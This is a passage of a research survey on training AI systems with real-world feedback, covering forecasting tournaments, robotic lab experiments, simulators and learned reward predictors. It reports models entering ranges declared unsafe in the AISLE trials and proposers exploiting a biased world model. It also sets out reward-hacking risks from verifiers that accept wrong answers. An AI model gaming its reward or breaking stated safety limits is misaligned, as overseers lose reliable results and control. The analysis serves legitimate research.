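Forecasting systems had already improved a great deal without training on outcomes. According to Thinking Machines, the most successful approach in tournaments had been to give a general model good research. As far as the team knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast, though the companies that make them don't publish everything they train on. Mantic's system beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup with no training on outcomes.

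The clearest record of the improvement comes from a series of Metaculus tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) with a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

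| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The figures come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did (for example, 57% instead of 70%). At −0.26, the difference is less than 1%. The result is a statistical tie, but the p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team may still be noticeably better. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine of ten in the spring.

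Bots have also won an open contest, the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. On 20 August, de Neufville counted AI systems in five of the top ten places, including first (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). When the contest ended in September, they held the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and considers them weaker evidence than a strict head-to-head test.

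A third comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

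The Metaculus tournaments also give some idea of where the improvement came from. Metaculus enters its own bots, which each combine a general model with a news search and a short prompt that has hardly changed since 2024. One of these bots won in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. Better general models alone therefore can't explain the results of the leading bots. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services in parallel, uses commercial models to make the forecasts and combines multiple runs. Its maker doesn't mention training on outcomes in the bot's public description.

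A survey of bot makers doesn't show how much each ingredient contributes. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared 33 features with the spring scores of about 40 bots. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with a good score (0.42), but with so many features tested, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance. The 33 features did not include whether the maker had trained a model to forecast.

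Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, the combined benefit of everything the specialists add, including research tools, combined forecasts and any outcome training, equals about half a year of progress in general models, and outcome training accounts for only part of it.

Training may come to matter more. The forecasting company Torchcast had the top three entries on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, using a mixture of its own trained models and commercial ones. The company Lightning Rod reports in *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* that a small model trained on resolved events ranked first on another leaderboard. But a whole system's rank doesn't show how much of its score came from the training. To measure that, a developer has to run the same system with and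 without the training, as Mantic did.

### Questions that take years

These results all concern short-range questions. FutureWorld's questions resolve in a day. The spring Metaculus tournament opened in January, and all its questions had resolved by the end of May. ForecastBench puts a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission. Developers can't measure how well today's models forecast five years ahead until 2031, when those models will no longer be in use.

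Good short-range scores are weak evidence of long-range skill, because an error that hardly matters over a month can become large over several years. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given month, and a forecaster believes the chance is 1%. On a one-month question, the mistake worsens the average Brier score by 0.01², or 0.0001. Over five years, the true chance of the event happening at least once is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, while the forecaster says 45%. The same mistake now worsens the score by about 0.06, more than 600 times as much. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the error would take about 3,000 independent one-month questions, but only about 50 five-year questions.

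Questions that resolve within a few weeks also reward favoring the status quo, a habit that may fail over longer periods. Metaculus prompts its bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a few weeks, but over several years there is more time for something unusual to happen and for one change to cause others.

AI is one field that changes too quickly for this habit. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one within months. The forecasters' excellent records on ordinary questions did not predict this error.

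Developers also can't easily train a model to make better long-range forecasts. The past events they can use cover only the time since the model's knowledge cutoff, and a live question about 2031 gives no reward until 2031. A rubric could score the forecast today, but UniPat's method needs outcomes to choose the rubric, and the outcomes so far come from short-range questions.

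## Laboratory experiments as the source of feedback

A laboratory can run experiments to get feedback instead of waiting for events, as a forecaster must. A model proposes experiments, the laboratory runs them, and the results shape the next proposals. Researchers call this cycle *lab-in-the-loop*. The term covers three ways of using the results, only one of which trains the language model.

### What changes after each round

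In the simplest version, researchers put the results of one batch of experiments in the model's prompt before it proposes the next batch. The model itself doesn't change. GPT-5 worked this way in the protein-production experiment by Smith and colleagues.

A model that learns only from its prompt loses what it learned when the next project begins, unless someone stores it. In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model controlled a robot arm that mixes solutions, and software wrote down lessons after each task. One lesson was that a solution starting at pH 7.74 needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. With relevant lessons added to the model's prompt, the system finished tasks that involved adjusting a solution's pH in about half the time, without any change to the model's weights.

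In the second version, researchers refit a small specialist predictor after every round, using all the measurements so far. The predictor might be a simple regression that estimates how well each variant of a protein will work. Its estimates help to choose what to measure next. A language model may be used to help set up the predictor, but it doesn't learn anything lasting from the results.

In the third version, RL updates the language model's own weights, with the experimental results as the reward. Bereket and Leskovec did this with archived results, and the company Periodic Labs plans to do it with its own experiments. This version needs far more data than the other two. A model can use a single result in its prompt, and a regression can start with a few dozen measurements, but the RL projects described so far have mostly used thousands of outcomes.

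### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, runs a laboratory whose robots take instructions from software. Smith and colleagues, from Ginkgo and OpenAI, asked GPT-5 to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein in a broth of cell contents. The protein is a common test case because it glows, so a machine can measure how much of it a reaction has made. Each round had six steps:

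1. *Design.* GPT-5 plans plates with 384 tiny wells each. A plate holds 78 recipes in four copies, which takes up 312 wells. The other 72 hold control reactions and known amounts of the protein for comparison.
2. *Validation.* A program checks each plate against the available ingredients, the permitted volumes and the required layout. Some designs fail, so the team requested twice as many as it needed.
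3. *Mixing.* Robots dispense the ingredients, the DNA that encodes the protein, and the cell contents. Each well holds 20 microlitres.
4. *Incubation.* The plates stay at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
5. *Measurement.* A plate reader measures the glow, and software converts it to grams of protein per litre.
6. *Analysis.* GPT-5 receives the data, writes a laboratory notebook entry with its interpretation and new hypotheses, and designs the next plates.

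The validation program caught nearly all the unusable designs. Only two of the 480 plates the robots ran had fundamental errors. In one, the recipes overfilled the wells, and in the other, a unit conversion mistake left only glucose and ribose in each well.

Over six rounds, the cost of the best recipe fell to $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record, which another team published in August 2025. The new recipe also made 27% more protein per litre. The table shows the size of each round and the main changes people made.

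| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Added more ingredients, changed the DNA and improved the cell contents; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record |
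| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Introduced an expert-written scoring guide for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The rounds add up to 28,008 recipes, although Smith and colleagues give the total as 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues' paper includes both totals, giving 480 plates and 29,527 recipes for the six rounds, and 580 plates and 36,000 recipes for everything the team ran in six months. The 100 or so extra plates held about 65 recipes each, close to the average of 62 in the six rounds, so they were probably ordinary screening plates, not small follow-up tests. The total of 29,527 is the better measure of how much feedback GPT-5 received.

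### Why a one-day reaction took a month

The reaction doesn't always need 20 hours. The team incubated some plates with shaking for only 6 hours when suitable instruments were free, and left others in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

Running large batches took up much of each month. The last three rounds took two months and used 238 plates, or about four a day. At that pace, the 128 plates of the final round alone would take a month. The robots could probably have gone faster, since the average includes days when they were idle or doing other work. Splitting the same 480 plates into 40 batches of 12 would have given GPT-5 many more chances to learn from its results.

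The first three rounds took about four months, although they used roughly the same number of plates as the last three. Staff had to solve several practical problems in that time. Some ingredients formed solid particles in the stock solutions, so staff tested replacements by hand. GPT-5 proposed so many new ingredients that the team asked it to rank them, then bought the ones that were commercially available, which excluded most of the enzymes it proposed. Staff also ordered new DNA and improved how they prepared the cell contents, which involves growing bacteria, breaking them open and removing the debris. Later, they retested the best recipes by hand in small tubes.

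### How much of the saving was GPT-5's work

GPT-5 contributed useful chemistry. Before it had seen the paper on the previous record, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made that record possible, including ribose and potassium phosphate. Some of its other suggestions ended up in the best recipes.

But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because the team didn't test another way of choosing recipes on the same equipment. Standard statistical optimisation, or even random variation around a good recipe, might also have found improvements with 480 plates. The biggest jump came in round 4, when the team changed the DNA, the cell contents, the data and the tools at once.

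The published costs also suggest that much of the saving came from the set-up. The previous record cost $1,676 per litre of reaction, and the new recipe cost about $1,283. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the cell contents and DNA account for about $330 of that $393 difference. GPT-5 didn't choose the amount of either. The standard set-up gave every reaction 25% cell contents by volume, compared with 30% in the previous record, and a little over half as much DNA.

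The rest of the reduction in cost per gram came from making more protein per litre. GPT-5's recipes probably helped, but the improved cell contents may have helped too. Smith and colleagues also took the previous record's yield from the earlier publication, so differences between the two laboratories may account for some of the gap.

GPT-5's feedback also came mostly from 384-well plates, while the figure of $422 per gram comes from small tubes. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the plates, probably because less oxygen reached the reaction. The plate results were therefore a *surrogate measure*, an early measurement that stands in for the result that matters. A different recipe made 0.72 grams per litre in the plates and cost only slightly more in the tubes, at $430 per gram.

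The team also tried using a language model's judgement to choose experiments. In the first three rounds, a second model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs continued to fall in two rounds without scoring. This wasn't a controlled test, but it doesn't support the idea that a model's opinion of a design can replace the experiment.

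Smith and colleagues write that the laboratory produced data "at a scale sufficient to support reinforcement learning". It made almost 150,000 measurements, far more than there were outcomes in most of the forecasting projects. But all the measurements concerned one protein in one type of broth, so a model trained on them might learn little about other experiments. When the team used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel.

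### Testing whether models use the results

A model's proposals can improve from round to round without the model learning from the results. People may give it better ingredients, or it may try enough of its initial ideas to find a good one. Researchers can test directly whether the model is learning from the results by hiding them and checking whether its choices get worse.

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, ran this test on archived CRISPR screens, the gene experiments that Bereket and Leskovec also used. They collected 1,389 screens and kept 20 of the most recent for the final test. For each test screen, a language model read a description of the experiment and chose 100 genes. It was then told which were *hits*, meaning that altering the gene had the effect the experimenters were looking for, and chose another 100. After ten rounds, it had chosen about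 5% of the genes. The score is the number of hits found divided by the number expected from choosing at random.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.04 |
| BioBO, a predictor refitted for each screen | 2.59 |
| GLM-5.1, results hidden | 3.65 |
| GLM-5.1, results shown | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, results hidden | 4.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, results shown | 4.71 |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |

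Hiding the results consistently lowered the language models' scores, so the models did use the feedback, but not much. GLM-5.1 and Gemini kept about nine tenths of their advantage over random choice when they couldn't see any results, so most of their success came from what they already knew. Some of that may have been the answers themselves, since the test screens date from after 2021 and newer models may have read the published results. If so, the comparison understates how much feedback would help with a new experiment.

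AssayFormer, a small neural network that Edwards and colleagues trained on 1,349 older screens, makes more use of results. It takes the description of a screen and the results so far, and ranks the remaining genes. Its weights don't change during a new screen, because it learned from the old ones how to respond to a hit or a miss. In the last stage of training, the team used RL and rewarded only the hits beyond those found by a similar network that saw no results, which raised AssayFormer's score from 3.83 to 4.83.

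In one test screen, results were available for 300 genes, 24 of them hits. AssayFormer's next batch of 100 contained 11 hits when it was given those results and 7 when it wasn't. The best method in the study used a language model to choose the first three batches, when there were few results to learn from, and AssayFormer to choose the rest. It found 27.7% of all the hits.

The team also trained a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to choose genes. Its score rose from 2.65 to 3.56 after it learned to imitate GLM-5.1's choices, and to 3.69 after RL on the archived results. With only 20 test screens, the small gain from RL may be due to chance. The number of past experiments seemed to matter more than the size of the model. AssayFormer's average score more than doubled as the number of training screens increased, with no sign of levelling off. Making the network almost 40 times larger helped very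 little.

### A study that found no benefit from repeated feedback

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, found no detectable benefit from giving a language model repeated feedback. They used 36 archived experiments that measured how well thousands of variants of a protein worked. Their system started with 96 measurements, about as many as fit on one plate, and revealed another 96 in each of six rounds. After every round, it refitted a small regression to predict how well the remaining variants would work.

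A language model, Claude Opus 5, controlled 15 of the regression's settings, including which features of the protein to use and how to choose the next 96 variants. Each round, it read a report on the regression's errors and could then revise the settings. The main test compared it with software that changed settings at random. The regression's ranking of unseen variants scored 0.590 with the language model and 0.597 with random changes, a difference well within chance.

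The language model helped the regression identify the best variants. The system recovered 39.1% of them, compared with 35.9% with random changes. But it recovered 39.0% when the language model gave advice only once, at the start. The later advice could still have a small benefit, of up to about 1.3 percentage points, that was obscured by chance.

The two studies disagree mainly because only one of them stopped the whole system from learning from results. Edwards and colleagues hid the results from the language model, which was the only part of their system that could have learned from them. Zeng and Luo let the regression keep learning from every new batch and only prevented the language model from changing its advice, so their study doesn't show that experimental results are useless.

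The language models' tasks also differed. A hit in a CRISPR screen points to a particular gene, and a model with some knowledge of biology can then suggest other genes that work with it. There are fewer such clues for choosing a regression's settings, and the best settings may hardly change as more measurements arrive.

The report that Zeng and Luo's model read each round could also be misleading. The report estimated the regression's accuracy from the variants measured so far, which could differ a lot from the rest when the system picked them for being promising or unusual. Under one such selection rule, the estimates were much further from the regression's real accuracy than without such selection.

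Both studies used archived results, which made the comparisons possible. Edwards and colleagues could run the same screen with and without the results because every gene's result was already recorded. Smith and colleagues would have had to pay for a second set of plates in Ginkgo's laboratory, designed by a copy of GPT-5 that never saw any results. Without that comparison, the falling costs don't show how much GPT-5 learned from its experiments.

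### Periodic Labs and nature as the training environment

Periodic Labs wants to train a language model on the results of its own experiments. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and led post-training at OpenAI, founded the company with the materials scientist Ekin Dogus Cubuk. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* quotes its plan to build "a physical reward function" in which "nature is our RL environment". The model would read the scientific literature, use simulations to narrow down candidate materials, have a laboratory make and measure the most promising ones, and learn from the results.

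Machine Heart's *ChatGPT Co-creator Liam Fedus* (2026) reports Fedus's reasons for building a laboratory instead of training on published experiments. Two groups can do the same experiment and get different results. Papers often leave out details that matter, and they rarely report failures, so a model trained on them learns mostly from successes. The company's launch announcement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), also describes negative results as valuable and seldom published.

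Fedus chose materials because experiments on them are fairly quick and not too noisy, and good simulators already exist for many of them. The company records each experiment's purpose, how the staff carried it out, and the result. It briefly had scientists wear cameras, but they disliked this, so they now make voice recordings and upload their notebooks. Even the small first laboratory soon produced more data than the scientists could interpret.

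Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, in September 2026. Neon has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which show how the atoms in a material are arranged. Neon did better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

Neon is a step towards the plan, because a laboratory has to identify what it made before it can reward a model for making it. Diffraction patterns can be hard to read, and a wrong reading would produce a wrong reward. Neon's results are evidence that laboratory data can help a model read measurements better, but they don't show whether a model can learn from such rewards to choose better experiments.

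### Two days to design, three weeks to test

AI can now design candidate proteins much faster than laboratories can test them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described how Claude designed *binders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets. Claude ran specialised design software and chose which candidates to send for testing. In one version of the experiment, it had 48 hours to work and could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on H100 chips. The laboratory work took longer, and Twist Bioscience's *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered* reports returning data on 1,260 designs in under 21 days.

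The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked. Against one target, 40% of the designs from one Claude model worked, compared with 3.7% of those from people who had entered a competition to design binders for that target.

In a second project, an internal research model at Anthropic designed proteins that bind to neurotoxins from scorpion venom. It worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, which Anthropic wrote with the investment research firm Citrini Research (Anthropic, *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins*, 2026). Machine Heart's *AI Scientists' Last Exam* (2026) reports that Claude generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours. Citrini's *Citrini Therapeutics* (2026) describes a run that began one day and was finishing the next morning, with more than 300 AI agents and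 as many chips working at once, so the 64 hours may include more than that run.

Laboratories tested 211 of the designs, about one in 1,500, and 17 met the standard for binding. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026), these included binders for four of the five toxins, but nobody has shown that any of them neutralises venom. Binding is another surrogate measure, since a protein can attach to a toxin without stopping it from doing harm.

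Software did nearly all the selection in this project. Claude sent its designs to the laboratory at the end of the run, so the results couldn't improve them. If Claude used the results to design a second batch, it would have to wait for the laboratory again. Each round would take two days of design and 21 days of testing, so a year would allow about 16 rounds.

The results would also be a small dataset for training. When 8% of designs succeed, each pass or fail result provides at most about 0.4 bits of information, so 211 results provide at most 85 bits. Measuring how strongly each protein binds would provide more information.

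### A laboratory that marks any model

Most laboratories are set up for one project, so it is hard to compare models or reuse the feedback. AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), led by four universities and reported on by Machine Heart in November 2026, turns automated laboratories into a shared verifier. A model sends instructions in a standard format, a laboratory carries them out, and the model receives the measurements and chooses the next step. The team took nine months to get the whole system working.

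The AISLE team's first trials used two laboratories and 4,079 real experiments. The tasks included mixing liquids to match a colour, finding a formula that works at a given acidity, and estimating a chemical property from measurements of light. The experiments took 46,626 minutes, or about 11 minutes each. At that rate, a laboratory running one experiment at a time could mark about 126 attempts a day. DeepSeek's RL training on maths and code used about 5.3 million marked attempts, which would take that laboratory about 115 years. Training does not always need that many attempts, since forecasting models have improved with a few thousand outcomes. But the AISLE team chose these tasks partly because they were quick and cheap, and many experiments in biology take days.

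GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models that completed all the laboratory tests, with 41.19 points out of 100. None of the models met all the safety requirements. In the colour-matching task, the team declared certain ranges of colour unsafe and told the models to avoid them, but nearly all the models entered those ranges on their way to the target.

These shortcuts matter for safety, and RL would reinforce them if the reward depended only on the final colour. AISLE records every step, so a developer could also deduct reward for breaking a rule along the way.

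The trials also revealed that an automated pipette can gradually start to dispense too much or too little. The models adjusted their later instructions to compensate, but didn't reliably detect that the pipette needed recalibrating. A human technician would usually notice and fix this. In training, this kind of drift would do more damage than ordinary noise, because running more experiments wouldn't average it out.

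The AISLE team wants developers to use the system for training as well as testing. To save time and materials, a model can try many experiments in each laboratory's *digital twin*, a simulation of its equipment, before choosing which to run for real. The real results then correct the simulation.

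## Simulators and learned predictors in place of slow experiments

AISLE's digital twins let a model try an experiment in software before a laboratory runs it. Developers can also use this kind of software to estimate an experiment's result and reward the model based on the estimate, without waiting for the real result. They then run only a few real experiments or none.

The program can be a *simulator*, which calculates the result from known laws such as the equations for fluid flow, or a *learned predictor*, which estimates it from the results of past experiments. A simulator goes wrong when its equations leave out something that matters. A learned predictor is least reliable for experiments unlike those in its records. This is a particular problem in RL because training changes what the model proposes.

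### Rewards from simulation code

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) used simulators to test language models, not to train them, in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*. They collected 350 published sets of equations describing biological systems and hid the reactions. A language model could choose the starting amount of each substance, see how the simulated concentrations changed, and try to work out the hidden reactions. Each experiment takes only a short computation, and the right answer is known exactly. But the equations leave out part of the physiology, so an answer that is correct for the simulator is only approximately correct for the cell.

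Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, used simulations for training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to repair two scientific programs that they had deliberately broken. LAPS simulates plasma, and the other program, part of MITgcm, simulates ocean chemistry. After each attempt, software compiled the repaired code, ran the simulation and compared its output with that of the correct version, within tolerances that experts had approved. The reward was

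reward = max(0, (r − f) / (1 − f)),

where r is the repaired program's score and f is the broken program's score. If the broken program already scored 0.6, a repair that raised the score to 0.8 would earn 0.5, and leaving the code alone would earn nothing.

After 30 training steps, the average reward on tasks held out from training had risen from 0.357 to 0.857 for LAPS, equivalent to fully repairing 12 of the 14 test tasks instead of 5. For the ocean program, it had risen from 0.286 to 0.571, equivalent to fully repairing 12 of 21 instead of 6. A typical step took 3,210 seconds, so 30 steps would take a little over a day.

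The tasks were easier than ordinary debugging because the instructions gave the file, line and type of edit needed. The test tasks came from the same two programs as the training tasks. The reward measures whether the code reproduces the reference simulation, not whether that simulation matches the real ocean. That is enough for training a model to repair code, but training one to design experiments would also require the simulation to match nature.

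In an earlier run, attempts that reached a length limit scored zero, the same as failed repairs. The reward rose at first, then fell below its starting point, while the model wrote less and less in each turn. Geng and colleagues fixed this by counting the unfinished attempts in the group's average reward but excluding them from the training update.

### Rewards from a virtual cell

Many biological questions can't be answered by simulating known equations, so developers use learned predictors instead. A *virtual-cell model* is trained on large collections of past measurements to predict how cells behave. *Reasoning with cells*, from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, introduced rBio, a language model trained with rewards from virtual-cell models, including TranscriptFormer.

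The accompanying paper, *rbio1*, by Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, reports a detailed test with a much simpler predictor. The language model answers questions such as whether turning down the gene AARS in a line of liver cells would change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. A small neural network, fitted to experiments on three cell lines, predicts the answer for a fourth. If the network predicts a 70% chance of an effect, the language model earns a reward of 0.7 for answering yes and 0.3 for answering no. With an experimental result, the reward would be 1 or 0.

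The language model trained this way did about as well on the fourth cell line as one trained directly on the experiments from the other three. A model trained on experiments from all four lines did better. It found slightly more of the real effects and wrongly predicted an effect for 6.1% of the gene pairs that had none, compared with 9.8% for a predictor-trained model. With only a fifth of the data, combining predicted and experimental rewards worked better than either alone.

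So the predictor reduced the need for new experiments, but only by reusing old ones. *PertMind* (2026) rewards a language model without a predictor, using measured responses from public collections. This avoids the predictor's errors but limits training to experiments already done.

Biologists also disagree about how to tell whether a virtual cell is accurate. *CellRFT* (2026) used RL to improve virtual-cell models on the measures researchers use to evaluate them, and found that improving one measure could worsen another. The organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition, changed their scoring criteria between 2025 and 2026.

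### Predicting the result of a training run

AI research has the same problem, because testing an idea for improving a language model usually means training one. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate that one test on a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 hours on a B200 chip. An RL run with 25,600 proposals would need about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million.

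*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) nevertheless used real training runs as the reward. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an experiment of the same kind, which required 256 chips working at once for each batch of one type of idea and 1,024 for the other. The average reward rose, but the best ideas didn't improve.

A *research world model* predicts the result of an AI experiment without running it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether ordinary language models could do this, using 2,653 records of real experiments that had taken 171,862 chip-hours. The model read a description of the set-up and the proposed change, then predicted the gain. Including results from earlier experiments in the prompt raised the average correlation between predicted and real rankings across five set-ups from 0.51 to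 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In one of those set-ups, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models. The weakest model, when given records, ranked changes better than the strongest model without them. For one model, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89. So the predictor mainly lacked experimental data, which more computing at prediction time can't replace.

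Lin and colleagues used a research world model as the reward for training another model, called the *proposer*. The proposer was Qwen3.8-27B, and the world model was GPT-6 Sol, whose weights stayed fixed. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, turned proposals into working code. The team had run 300 experiments on 40 training tasks, each with its own type of model, size, training budget and standard recipe, and gave the world model 100 of the results. Training then worked as follows:

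1. *Proposing.* The proposer reads a task and a short history of earlier experiments, then writes eight proposals, such as a different schedule for the learning rate.
2. *Predicting.* The world model reads each proposal along with its records and predicts how much the change would reduce the trained model's error on unseen text.
3. *Scaling.* Software divides the predicted gain by a typical size for that task and limits the result to between −6 and 6, so that no task or extreme prediction dominates.
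4. *Adjusting.* Proposals that differ from the others in the group get a small bonus, and those that can't be implemented get −6.
5. *Updating.* RL makes the higher-scoring proposals more likely, without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The adjustment step also penalises repetition. A proposal that copies the standard recipe or an experiment in the history scores one point less than the lowest-scoring valid new proposal in its group. If the valid new proposals score 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0, the repeat scores −0.6, however large its predicted gain. Without this rule, the proposer could keep getting high rewards for proposals already known to work.

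The team also checked the world model after steps 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 training steps. They ran some of the proposals it rated highest, 100 across the three checks, and added the real results to its records. Including the initial 100, they used 200 real runs to train on about 24,600 proposals.

Those 200 runs averaged about 14 chip-hours each. At that rate, running every proposal would have cost about $4.8 million, whereas the whole project, including RL, cost $56,100. Delay was a smaller problem than cost, because a run took less than two hours on average and many could have run at once.

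### What happened when the ideas were run

Lin and colleagues tested the proposer on 10 new tasks, with 78 different experiment histories. Each system wrote four proposals per history, and the team ran them all. Sixty histories involved ordinary language models, which generate one token after another, and the other 18 involved diffusion language models, which fill in masked text. The table shows gains in thousandths of a bit per byte of text for ordinary models and in hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. Both gains measure how much better the trained model predicts unseen text.

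| Proposer | Average gain, ordinary models | Harmful proposals, ordinary models | Average gain, diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after RL | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

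The trained proposer beat GPT-6 Sol even though all its predicted rewards came from GPT-6 Sol. This is possible if judging a proposal is easier than thinking of a good one, as Wei's law suggests. Training the same small model to imitate all 300 recorded proposals, or only the successful ones, made it worse on ordinary models.

The advantage on ordinary models was narrower than the average gain suggests. About four fifths of the total gain came from one model family, Qwen3, which made up only 12 of the 60 histories. Without that family, the trained proposer averaged 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the best alternative. The trained proposer beat GPT-6 Sol with records on only 52% of the 60 histories. On another family, NanoChat, its proposals made the models slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records did better on all 17 histories.

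However, the Qwen3 result doesn't seem to depend on earlier experiments with that family. When the team removed all Qwen3 experiments from training and from the world model's records, the trained proposer still averaged 53.7 on Qwen3, compared with 21.6 for the best alternative. All the test models had fewer than 500 million parameters, so it's unclear whether the same changes would help a much larger one.

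### Why most approved designs can be bad

A predictor can be right about most designs and still approve mostly bad ones. Suppose 1% of candidate designs are good, and a predictor approves all of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it approves all 100 good designs and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. About 83% of the approved designs are therefore bad, even before any training.

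Such a predictor is still useful for choosing what to test. Testing 100 approved designs would find about 17 good ones, compared with one among 100 random candidates. If the predictor wrongly approved 0.5% of bad designs instead of 5%, the share of approved designs that are bad would fall to 33%.

Using the same predictor as a reward is riskier. The 5% error rate is an average over the original candidates, but training moves the model towards whatever the predictor approves. If the predictor always approves one type of bad design, and the model can produce that type easily, the model may learn to produce little else. The approval rate would then approach 100% while the share of good designs fell towards zero.

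Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a second proposer without updating the world model's records. At step 16, the world model correctly picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128 it was right only 37% of the time, worse than guessing. With regular updates, its accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

One of the errors involved a change to how many tokens NanoChat processes before each update. The initial records had no example of this change, and the world model predicted a reward of about 1, when the real reward was about −1.5. Without updates to the world model, the share of NanoChat training proposals that included the change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the main experiment, the first check ran seven such proposals, and five made NanoChat worse. The predicted reward then fell to −1.66, and by step 64 only 8% of the NanoChat proposals included the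 change.

More training against the same predictor can't fix such errors. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, write the predicted reward as

predicted reward = real reward + bias + noise.

Averaging removes noise but not bias. A proven upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible score includes a term proportional to B², where B is the largest bias. That term doesn't depend on the number of training steps or the size of each update. A particular run may do better than the bound.

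### Errors that the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the reward rises while the model gets worse. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). Training rewards only a higher p. Correctness falls when

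p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers are accepted. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 90% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 60%, correct answers fall from 40% to 36% of the total. Errors can also reinforce themselves, because the more often the model makes an accepted error, the more that error contributes to the next update.

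The developer can't tell from the training record whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. If the verifier gives the same marks when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong, the prompts, answers, rewards and updates will look the same in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitoring program limited to this record can tell the cases apart. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

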